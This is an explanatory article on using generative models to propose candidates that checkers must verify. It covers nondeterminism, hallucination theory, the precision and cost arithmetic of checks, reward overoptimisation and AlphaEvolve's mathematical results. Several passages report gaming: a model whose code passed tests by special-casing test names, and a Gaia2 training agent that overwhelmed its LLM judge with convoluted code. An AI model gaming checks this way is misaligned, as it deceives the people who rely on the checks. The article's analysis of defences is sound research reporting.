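# Using generative models to propose solutions that have to be checked

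## Why generated answers are treated as candidates

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, code or molecular structures after training on many existing examples. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text, including computer programs, mathematical proofs, legal briefs and lists of hypotheses. Laboratories and companies now use such models to propose solutions to problems that nobody has solved yet.

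A generative model's wrong proposals usually read just as well as its right ones. People who use models to propose solutions therefore treat each output as a *candidate*, a proposal that something other than the model that produced it still has to check. The *generator* is the model, or system of models, that produces candidates. The *checker* is whatever accepts, rejects or scores them, and it may be a program, a person, another model or a laboratory experiment.

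### Sampling, and why the same request gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After "The capital of France is", one token has nearly all the probability, so almost every draw picks it. After "A good name for the cat would be", the probability is spread over hundreds of tokens, so two runs may differ from the first word. Once they differ, they tend to stay different, because each chosen token affects the probabilities of later ones.

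A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most probable tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable one, but the same request can still produce different answers. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

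The cause is rounding. Computers keep only so many digits of a number, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the model's internal sums. The numbers behind each user's answer therefore vary very slightly with how busy the server is, which can change the model's choice between two nearly tied tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports similar effects from changing the number or version of the graphics processors. The effect is worst in reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, so a rounding difference near the start can lead to a different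 argument and sometimes a different conclusion.

Thinking Machines rewrote the routines responsible so that batch size no longer affected their results, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. Repeatability is therefore an engineering problem with a known solution, though the solution slows generation. A test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

### Repeatability is not correctness

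A system is repeatable if the same input always yields the same output. An output is correct if it meets a specification, which states what the output must be like. People often confuse repeatability with correctness, perhaps because ordinary software tends to have both.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Without any randomness, the model would give the same date every time, but there would be no better reason to expect that date to be right. Answers can also vary without being wrong, as in the Feynman texts, where "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both true.

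Unlike a generative model's answers, the output of a sorting routine does not have to be checked each time. The routine's specification fits in a sentence: the output contains exactly the items of the input, in ascending order. A programmer can prove once that the routine meets this specification for every possible list. Such a proof is possible even when the routine uses randomness. One common version of the quicksort algorithm picks its dividing points at random, so its steps can differ each time it sorts the same list, but the result is always sorted.

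Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model, and it is hard to see what such a proof would establish. The computer scientist William Bowman argues in *Against Vibes* (2026) that a model works as designed when it produces text statistically related to the prompt, whether that text is true or false. Testing a model on a set of questions can measure how often it errs, but a 5% error rate does not identify which answers are wrong, so each output has to be judged separately.

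### Why the errors are fluent

Plausible falsehoods from language models are usually called hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues (three of the four worked at OpenAI at the time) offer a two-part explanation for them.

The first reason concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to match the probabilities of a huge collection of text. The model learns spelling, grammar and the general shape of a biography because they follow patterns, but a stranger's birthday can't be inferred from a pattern. If the date appears nowhere in the training text, the model has still learned that a date belongs in that position, so it spreads its probability over many dates and samples one, which is correct only by chance.

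Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by way of a simpler task: given a statement, decide whether it is valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can do this task after a fashion, by accepting a statement whenever the model's probability for it exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid statements. They then show that

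error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining pushes this difference towards zero. So wherever a model cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones, it must also generate errors, even if its training text contained none. In a simplified setting of arbitrary facts, the error rate is at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays occur only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

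That bound covers only freshly pretrained models. Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", and the second part of the explanation covers why this has worked less well than hoped. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks examined, nine graded this way. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested four leading models of 2025 on 4,326 factual questions, each of which stated the penalty for a wrong answer. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always answered "I don't know" would have done.

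Later work partly supports this account. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten small open models. Just before the first word of each reply, they compared the score of the best token for starting an answer with that of the best token for declining. The difference helped indicate whether a question was answerable, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions on average. Components that promote answering act in earlier layers, while those that promote declining act later and often too weakly to reverse the result. It is not yet known whether the largest models behave the same way. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training cut wrong answers significantly without severely harming performance, particularly in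 larger models.

*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala from which the 2025 theorem grew, raises a more awkward problem for anyone seeking new results. That framework counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the distribution of documents, whether or not it is true, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. This does little harm with birthdays, but it means a new proof or molecule would count as a hallucination, because discoveries are absent from the training text too. The 2025 version partly meets this objection by letting the analyst define errors in any way, though the 20% figure still applies to arbitrary facts with one right answer each.

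Guessing is sometimes the right choice. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses L points, and no answer scores zero, guessing is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). For an answer that goes straight to a patient or a judge, L might be 9 or 99, so the model should not answer below 90% or 99% confidence, respectively. If a reliable checker that takes very little effort to run screens the answers first, L falls close to zero. Guesses with a 1% chance of being right are then worth making, even a thousand of them.

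### Citations that nobody looked up

Court cases are the best-documented examples of what happens when nobody checks generated answers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, lawyers with a limited research subscription used ChatGPT to find precedents and in 2023 filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and opposing counsel questioned the citations, the lawyers in effect used ChatGPT to check its own output, submitting supposed copies of the opinions that it had also generated. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

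*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, along with some where AI use remained an allegation. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Vaquill counts 1,492 US cases among the 2,184, with 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Some of the cases ended in warnings rather than sanctions. The counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contained inventions that went unnoticed, or how many AI-assisted filings were sound.

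Checking whether a case exists takes a minute or two with access to a law library. Charlotin's database also records filings that misrepresent real decisions, and someone has to read the decision to catch the error.

### The generate-and-check loop

Organised work with generators puts the check inside a loop of four steps. Suppose a delivery firm wants a shorter route through forty stops.

1. **State the problem.** The firm lists the stops and distances, requires the van to visit each stop once, and sets total distance as the score.
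2. **Generate.** The model proposes a route, or several hundred.
3. **Check.** A short program confirms that each route includes every stop and adds up the kilometres.
4. **Keep or revise.** The firm keeps the best route so far, and the model receives it, with its score, as the starting point for another attempt.

Step one is easy to underrate. If the firm forgets to require the van to return to the depot, the checker will accept routes that end forty kilometres away.

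The third step can take many forms, listed here in rough order of strictness. The result of a stricter check depends less on judgement and chance.

| Checker | How it works | What an acceptance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact computation | A program calculates the property in question, such as the length of a route | Whether that property was the one people wanted |
| Proof assistant | A program such as Lean verifies every step of a proof in a formal language | Whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant |
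| Tests | A program runs the candidate on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones | Every input that nobody chose |
| Expert reading | Someone who knows the field works through the candidate | Whatever the reader missed or took on trust |
| Experiment | A laboratory makes or measures the thing | Noise, chance, and conditions outside the laboratory |
| Later use | People adopt the candidate and see how it fares | How much of the outcome the candidate caused |

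A strict check doesn't necessarily measure the goal. An exact calculation of how tightly a molecule should bind can be correct but measure the wrong quantity, while tracking whether a drug helps patients over ten years is a loose and slow check that measures the goal directly. Software tests can also miss the goal. Bowman spent eight hours and several million tokens prompting Claude Opus 4.6 to write a program that he estimated would take 300 or 400 lines. The result passed the tests he had given it, partly by treating specific names from those tests as special cases, and he judged the code useless.

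### When checking is easier than finding

The loop saves work only if checking a candidate is easier than producing a good one by other means, as it often is. Someone who has forgotten the combination of a three-digit lock faces 1,000 possibilities, but testing any one of them takes a single pull. Bowman, who had forgotten the name of a piece of software, asked a model to "install that x11 fake gui thing", and the model supplied the name, the right version for his system and the command. Finding all that himself would have taken a tedious search, but he could check the answer by reading one line because he knew the right command when he saw it.

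The inequality of Kalai and colleagues also implies that generating valid statements is, in a precise sense, harder than recognising them. But it somewhat understates how hard checking is, because the errors in their judging task are picked at random from all the plausible ones, whereas a generator's actual errors are those the model rated likely. Bowman argues that, in practice, output optimised to look right takes more effort to check, and he expects the mistakes of better models to be subtler and harder to spot. The effort also depends on who does the checking. Bowman can judge generated code quickly in Racket, a programming language he knows well, but in C he would rather write the program himself.

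The advantage can disappear when a model answers a factual question and the user has no idea of the answer. The only way to verify it is then to find credible sources and read them, which is the search the model was supposed to replace. Bowman calls the model's work in such a case entirely wasted. He is right if the answer names no sources, but this seems a little harsh if it does, since looking up a named document is quicker than discovering that it exists.

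## What a check can and cannot guarantee

Three numbers describe how well a generator and a checker work together. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are correct, *a* the share of correct candidates that the checker accepts, and *b* the share of wrong candidates that it accepts (the false-pass rate). A perfect checker has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

### Coverage and precision

Each candidate is wrong with probability 1 − p. If the candidates are independent, all k of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is correct is

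coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, a hundred candidates give 63% coverage and a thousand give more than 99.9%. Coverage approaches 100% for any p above zero, so enough attempts can make up for a weak generator.

But someone still has to pick out the correct candidate. Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidates, of which 1% are correct, and the checker accepts 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. On average, 9.5 of the 10 correct candidates pass, along with 49.5 of the 990 wrong ones. Only 9.5 of the 59 accepted candidates are correct, or 16%. This share is the precision, and in general

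precision = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The checker in this example classifies any given candidate correctly 95% of the time, but 84% of the candidates it accepts are wrong because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones 99 to 1.

Precision doesn't depend on the number of candidates, k, so sampling more of them can't make up for a weak checker. Ten thousand candidates would give 95 correct and 495 wrong acceptances, which is still a precision of 16%. To reach 50% in this example, the false-pass rate would have to fall to just under 1%, and to reach 90%, to about 0.1%.

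*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the probability that a common procedure submits a correct answer. In this procedure, a system generates k candidates and submits one at random from those the checker accepts. If s = pa + (1 − p)b is the share of all candidates that pass, the probability is precision × (1 − (1 − s)^k). The table applies this formula to the example.

| Candidates | At least one is correct | Submitted answer is correct, one check | Submitted answer is correct, two independent checks |
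|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.95% | 0.90% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.3% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 16% | 54% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 16% | 78% |

With one check, generating more than about a hundred candidates is a waste of money.

### Adding a second check

The last column assumes a second, independent check with the same error rates. It accepts about 9.0 of the 9.5 correct candidates that passed the first check and about 2.5 of the 49.5 wrong ones, so precision rises to 78%. Each independent check multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong candidates by a/b, which is 19 here, so the ratio goes from 1 to 99 before any check to 19 to 99 after the first and 361 to 99 after the second. A third such check would bring precision to almost 99%.

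Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a wrong candidate that passes the first check is usually more likely than other wrong candidates to pass the second. Suppose a program crashes on empty lists but passes a set of tests that contains no empty list. If the same person writes a second set, it will probably omit empty lists too. If the second check accepted half of the 49.5 wrong survivors instead of 5%, precision would rise only to 27%. If it always gave the same result as the first, precision would stay at 16%.

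*Verification Trap* (2026) gives an example from programming requests that contain a false premise. A model wrote tests, and a selector used them to choose among 64 candidate programs. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 made almost no difference on one benchmark and reduced wrong selections only modestly on another, because the same false premise had influenced all the tests.

Asking the same kind of checker several times and taking the majority verdict can lower precision. Iyengar shows that this happens whenever the vote multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. With a pool of eight AI judges, extra votes did not help on a set of maths problems but added as much as 4.8 percentage points on graduate-level science questions. Putting more work into each check also has limits. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026),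 a system split solutions into ever smaller pieces and looked for errors in each. The number of wrong solutions it rejected rose at first and then levelled off.

### Repeated sampling in practice

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rises as a model makes more attempts. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on two sets of maths word problems, a set of formal proofs and a set of programming-contest problems, and up to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects on GitHub. On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total,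 while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

These figures count an issue as solved if any attempt passes the project's tests. The maths word problems had no such automatic check, and most of the benefit disappeared there. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the harder maths set (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote and with a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the method that gained most went from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote picks the most common answer, so it can't find a correct one that turns up once in a thousand attempts.

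The automatic checks also had faults. The tests for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems gave inconsistent results on the same candidate. In the programming-contest set, the tests for 35 of the 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct, so *a* was also below 1.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when tests pass wrong programs. They used two benchmarks of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. For each, they used the original tests as the checker and a much larger extended set to determine which programs were actually correct. They had at least 200 samples per HumanEval task for most models, and 50 per MBPP task. One incorrect function passed the original tests. It was meant to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned every decimal into a whole number. The original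 tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were wrong more often than those written by stronger models. For several weak models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than the share of tasks that GPT-4o got right on its first attempt, so no amount of resampling could have raised their accuracy to GPT-4o's.

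Stroebl and colleagues also found that accepted answers became less reliable as the number of attempts grew. The precision formula doesn't predict this because it assumes a single value of p, while real problems differ in difficulty. Their simplified model, with figures taken from Llama 3.1 8B, illustrates the effect. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 87%, and 42% are hard, with p = 13%. The checker accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. An answer accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. When the checker rejects the first attempt, the task is probably hard, so an answer accepted on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time, and on the third 42%. Precision on any one task still doesn't depend on k, but the tasks that need many attempts tend to be the ones with low precision.

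Coverage also grows more slowly when problems differ in difficulty. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the harder maths set 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, coverage would reach 96% after ten attempts. It actually reaches 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also attributes the slow, regular climb of the coverage curves to the many problems on which a model's success rate is close to zero.

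Later work supports the main finding that selection stops improving long before coverage does. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) examined 185 collections of scored answers, with a system submitting the highest-scoring answer. In the median collection, accuracy came within about three percentage points of its best value by the tenth sample.

Iyengar's work found that the false-pass rate depends on the generator as well as the checker. In a comparison of 17 models on HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch, as Bowman predicted, but their accepted answers can still be more reliable because they make fewer mistakes. If a is 1, a model that is right 90% of the time has a precision of 97% even with b at 31%, while one that is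 right 10% of the time has a precision of 88% with b at 1.5%. Anyone who switches to a better generator still has to measure the checker again.

A check can also do harm by rejecting correct work. In a test on real software issues, an AI agent resolved 32.5% of them with one attempt at each. When a language model screened the patches first, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the screen rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

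All these experiments used models that are now well behind the best, so the percentages will have changed. The ceiling set by precision applies to any generator whose checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, but not to one checked by a proof assistant, which should accept no invalid proofs. When b is zero, precision is 100% however small p is, and every increase in coverage is a real gain.

### What a correct candidate costs

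Let g be the cost of generating one candidate, c the cost of checking it, and L the loss from acting on a false pass. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability pa, so getting one such candidate takes 1/(pa) attempts on average. Each attempt costs g + c and has a probability of (1 − p)b of producing a false pass. Therefore

cost per correct accepted candidate = (g + c + (1 − p)bL) / (pa)

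*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. This is the same formula for the case where the checker is free and never makes mistakes.

Suppose that in the running example a candidate costs 10 cents to generate and 2 cents to check, and that each false pass wastes $20 of somebody's time. Generating and checking cost about $13 per correct candidate. There are also 5.2 false passes per correct candidate, which add $104 and bring the total to about $117. An independent second check, costing $2 per candidate and run only on the 59 that passed the first, would raise the cost of generating and checking to $26 but cut the cost of false passes to $5.50, for a total of about $32. If a person could do the job for $100, the generator would be worth using only with the second check.

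When generating and checking cost almost nothing, an answer is worth accepting if and only if precision is above the threshold for guessing, L/(1 + L), with L now measured in multiples of a correct answer's value. In the simplified model of Stroebl and colleagues, precision falls from 84% to 58% to 42% over the first three attempts. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the threshold is 50% and a user should stop after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, the threshold is 91% and even one attempt is not worthwhile. Similarly, in their experiments on real samples, when a false pass did four times as much harm as a correct answer did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, even with free computing.

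Bowman's account of when a generative model is useful has much the same structure, without the numbers. He compares the effort of encoding a task in a prompt, including the computing, with the effort of producing the result directly. He then compares the effort of verifying a generated result with that of verifying one made by other means. He counts the hours a person spends describing the problem, which the formula above leaves out. These hours are spent only once per description, so they matter less when one description serves for many solutions. He has no separate term for false passes, because to him verifying means establishing that the result meets its requirements. Most real checks don't establish that, so L has to be in the sum.

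Bowman also asks how much a task is about the process rather than the product. A student writes a factorial function to learn, and nobody needs the function itself. To limit its intellectual property risks, a company may forbid its engineers to contribute to open-source projects, and no inspection of the finished code could guarantee that the code is free of those risks. Better tests or easier ways to generate candidates would not help in either case.

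He predicts that models may become less useful as tasks grow more complex. In the formula, p falls while c rises, which seems right unless checking is automatic. He too makes an exception for highly automated formal verification.

The formula is difficult to apply in practice because somebody has to know p, a and b. Iyengar estimates them from a pilot, typically 8 to 64 samples per task on problems with known answers, and uses the estimates to decide how many candidates to generate, which models to use, and how much to check. In each setting, some version of this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. A pilot works for a company with thousands of similar tasks. For a problem that nobody has solved, no pilot can show whether p is one in a thousand or zero, and if p is zero, the cost per correct candidate is infinite.

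### Searching hard against a proxy

The arithmetic so far treats b as fixed. This is reasonable when a checker only accepts or rejects candidates, but many systems generate a large number and keep the one that scores highest. The score is usually a measurable proxy for what people want, and an extensive search tends to find candidates that score well without being what they want. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

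Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they let one large "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of its verdicts about which of two answers was better. Then they generated n answers to a prompt, picked the one with the highest proxy score, and looked up its gold score. As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. It followed the curve

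gold score = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. This form was chosen using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Luck is part of the explanation. If a score is the true quality plus a random error, the top scorer probably has both high quality and a lucky error. If quality and error vary equally and follow normal distributions, on average only half of the top scorer's lead over the mean comes from higher quality. But Gao and colleagues point out that luck can't explain everything, because under these assumptions a higher score would still mean higher quality on average, and the gold score would never fall.

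A larger search can return a worse result when a few candidates score extremely well for a bad reason. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 triggers a bug in the scoring program and gets the maximum score. The coverage formula applies to these candidates as it does to correct ones, so a search over 100 candidates has a 1% chance of including at least one, a search over 10,000 has a 63% chance, and a search over 100,000 is almost certain to. The search then returns that candidate because it outscores every legitimate one. Scoring well through a flaw in the checker, rather than by solving the problem, is called *checker exploitation*. Researchers working with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs with high scores, also ran into it.

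How far a search can safely go depends on the data used to train the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats the experiment with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It reports that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the logarithm of the number of comparisons and the amount of optimisation. For a search that picks the best of n candidates, this suggests that a proxy trained on ten times as much data supports at most about ten times as many candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which searching further must make the true result worse, and proposes a method for choosing where to stop.

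Exploitation is a greater danger when developers also use the checker to train the generator, because training reinforces any trick that scores well. During training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the language model serving as judge and led it to accept wrong answers. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on style. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such cases, distinguishes a plateau, where the true result stalls, from a divergence, where it gets worse. The proxy keeps rising in both cases, so developers who watch only the proxy can't tell them apart.

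One defence is to look for faults in the checker before a generator can exploit them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs automatically, to checkers that developers plan to use in training. Fuzzing can reveal, for example, that a checker accepts a program's printed output as proof that the program works. The Gaia2 researchers took solutions they knew to be correct and made some changes that should not matter and others that should make the solution fail. This gives an estimate of a and b before any search begins. However, the estimate of b covers only the kinds of error that the testers thought of, and a long search may find others.

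## AlphaEvolve: programs scored by a program

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, applies the generate-and-check loop to problems whose answers a computer can score. Language models write candidate programs, and a scoring program, which the user normally supplies, checks them. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports the system's successes and failures on 67 mathematical problems. The four-person team included the mathematician Terence Tao.

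### The loop, step by step

Suppose the task is to fit 26 circles of any size into a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

1. The user writes the scoring program. It takes a list of centres and radii, rejects the list if any circle crosses the edge of the square or overlaps another, and otherwise returns the sum of the radii.
2. The user supplies a simple starting program. One that puts 26 equal circles into the cells of a six-by-six grid scores 2.17. The best known packings score about 2.636.
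3. The harness (the code that runs the loop) picks some high-scoring programs from its store and puts them in a prompt, along with any advice from the user.
4. A language model writes a changed version of the code.
5. The harness runs the new program and passes its output to the scoring program, which stays the same throughout.
6. The harness stores the new program with its score and returns to step 3.

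The loop is evolutionary in that AlphaEvolve builds new programs from earlier ones that scored well. If it always revised the single best program, it could get stuck on a design that no small change improves, so it keeps a variety of programs. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) says that AlphaEvolve combines two older techniques. Island models develop several populations of programs separately, and MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind, even when another kind scores higher.

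AlphaEvolve evolves programs even when the user wants an object, such as a list of circles. Georgiev and colleagues explain why using the problem of joining 50 points with as many links as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four. An ordinary search adds and removes links one at a time, and it often stops at an irregular network that no single change improves. The best network, known as the Hoffman–Singleton graph, is highly regular, so a short program can generate it. Short programs can't generate most of the irregular networks where an ordinary search stops, so a search among programs tends to avoid them.

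### What changed since FunSearch

Google DeepMind's FunSearch used the same idea in 2023. It found new constructions for the cap set problem in combinatorics and better rules for packing items into bins. The AlphaEvolve paper compares the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code the model rewrites | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
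| Time to score a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors or accelerator chips |
| Model samples per problem | Millions | Thousands |
| Choice of model | Small models, with no gain from larger ones | Gains from the strongest models |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions only | Earlier solutions, background and feedback |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

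These are typical behaviours, not the results of a controlled comparison, but the fall in the number of samples is still striking. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, estimates that one FunSearch result took two million programs and $800 to $1,400 of cloud computing.

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so most independent experiments use open systems that other developers have written with the same design, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

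### Search mode and generaliser mode

A call to a language model takes far more computation than checking whether some circles overlap. A system that calls the model once for every packing therefore tests far fewer packings than the check would allow, and a conventional search that tries millions of them may well do better.

Georgiev and colleagues get round this with what they call *search mode*. Each candidate is now a program that searches for good constructions. It receives the best construction so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on it, and it is scored by the best construction it finds. One slow call to the model can set off millions of quick trials. Programs that explore widely tend to score well early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments tend to score well later. A chain of programs often produces the final construction, which can make it hard to say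 how the search got there. But the user only has to check the construction, not the code that produced it.

In *generaliser mode*, a candidate has to produce a construction for any problem size n, and its score is an average over many sizes. Georgiev and colleagues had more success when they showed the system its earlier best solutions only for small n, which seemed to encourage simpler and more general ideas. This mode can produce a formula that a mathematician can study, but the result needs a further check, because good scores at fifty sizes do not prove that the program works at every size.

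### Results on 67 problems

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems and improved on it in several. The table gives a selection.

| Problem | Best earlier result | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50992 | 1.5032 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.88922 | 0.961 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |
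| Difference bases (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390, after an expert supplied code |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Uncertainty principle (lower is better) | 0.3102 | 0.3216 |
| Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality (higher is better) | 1.5675, known to be optimal | 1.5080, or about 1.533 with hints |

The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. An arrangement of 593 spheres proves that the number in 11 dimensions is at least 593, but it doesn't lower the upper bound, which is currently 868. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve mainly for this kind of one-sided result, where a single example establishes a bound. Proving that no better example exists usually requires other methods.

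The scoring program added up the overlaps between spheres, but rounding usually left a tiny total instead of zero, so a further check was still needed. A mathematical argument provided it, showing that an arrangement with a total below about 10⁻²⁰ could be adjusted into one with no overlaps.

Some of the matches are less impressive than they look. For the Hausdorff–Young inequality, a classical result, AlphaEvolve almost immediately proposed the best function, the bell curve. Georgiev and colleagues take this as a sign that the language model recognised the problem. The models did not seem to recognise the researchers' version of the Hardy–Littlewood problem, where the obvious functions are not the best ones, and the search stopped well short of the known answer.

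The improvements may not last long either. On the second autocorrelation inequality, AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Two mathematicians then reached 0.9016 by a different method, and a longer AlphaEvolve run reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 flat pieces. In 2026, Farahbakhsh and colleagues reported 0.96275.

Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were within reach but that nobody had taken the time to find. They don't recommend it for problems that need a deep new idea. Its main advantage may be that it needs little preparation. Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average, so one team could try 67 of them.

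### Kakeya sets: a chain of checks

The finite-field Kakeya problem shows what has to happen after a program gets a good score in generaliser mode. (It is a different problem from the Kakeya conjecture in ordinary space, about which OpenAI published a claim in October 2026.)

Triples of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, form a grid of p × p × p points. The numbers wrap round, so 0 comes after p − 1. A line consists of the p points reached by repeatedly adding the same step to a starting point. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the problem is to make the set as small as possible.

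For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found Kakeya sets with exactly

¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛

points. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, plus an error of at most some constant times p. The gain is therefore small.

Most of the new set consists of the points (x, y, z) for which y + z + x² + g and y − z + x² + g are both squares in the wrap-around arithmetic, where g = (p − 1)/4. About half of the numbers are squares, so about a quarter of the points qualify, which accounts for the ¼p³. These points include a line in every direction (1, a, b). After t steps in that direction from (0, y₀, z₀), the first expression is t² + (a + b)t + (y₀ + z₀ + g). We can choose y₀ + z₀ to make this equal (t + (a + b)/2)², which is a square for every t, and choose y₀ − z₀ to do the same for the second expression. Some extra points with x = 0 supply lines in the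 remaining directions, where x never changes.

The result went through three checks.

The scoring program built the set for many large primes p and averaged the sizes after adjusting for p. This showed that the construction did well on those primes, but it left infinitely many untested.

Deep Think, a Google model for long reasoning, then derived the formula and wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Georgiev and colleagues compared the formula with the sizes they had recorded for several primes. The comparison is easy to repeat by hand for p = 5, where the formula gives 53 and a direct count shows that the set contains 53 of the 125 points. A wrong formula would be unlikely to match several such counts exactly, but the proof could still contain a faulty step.

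Finally, AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, turned the prose argument into a proof in Lean, which checks every step. This was possible because the argument, though long, was fairly elementary, and Lean's mathematical library already contained everything it needed.

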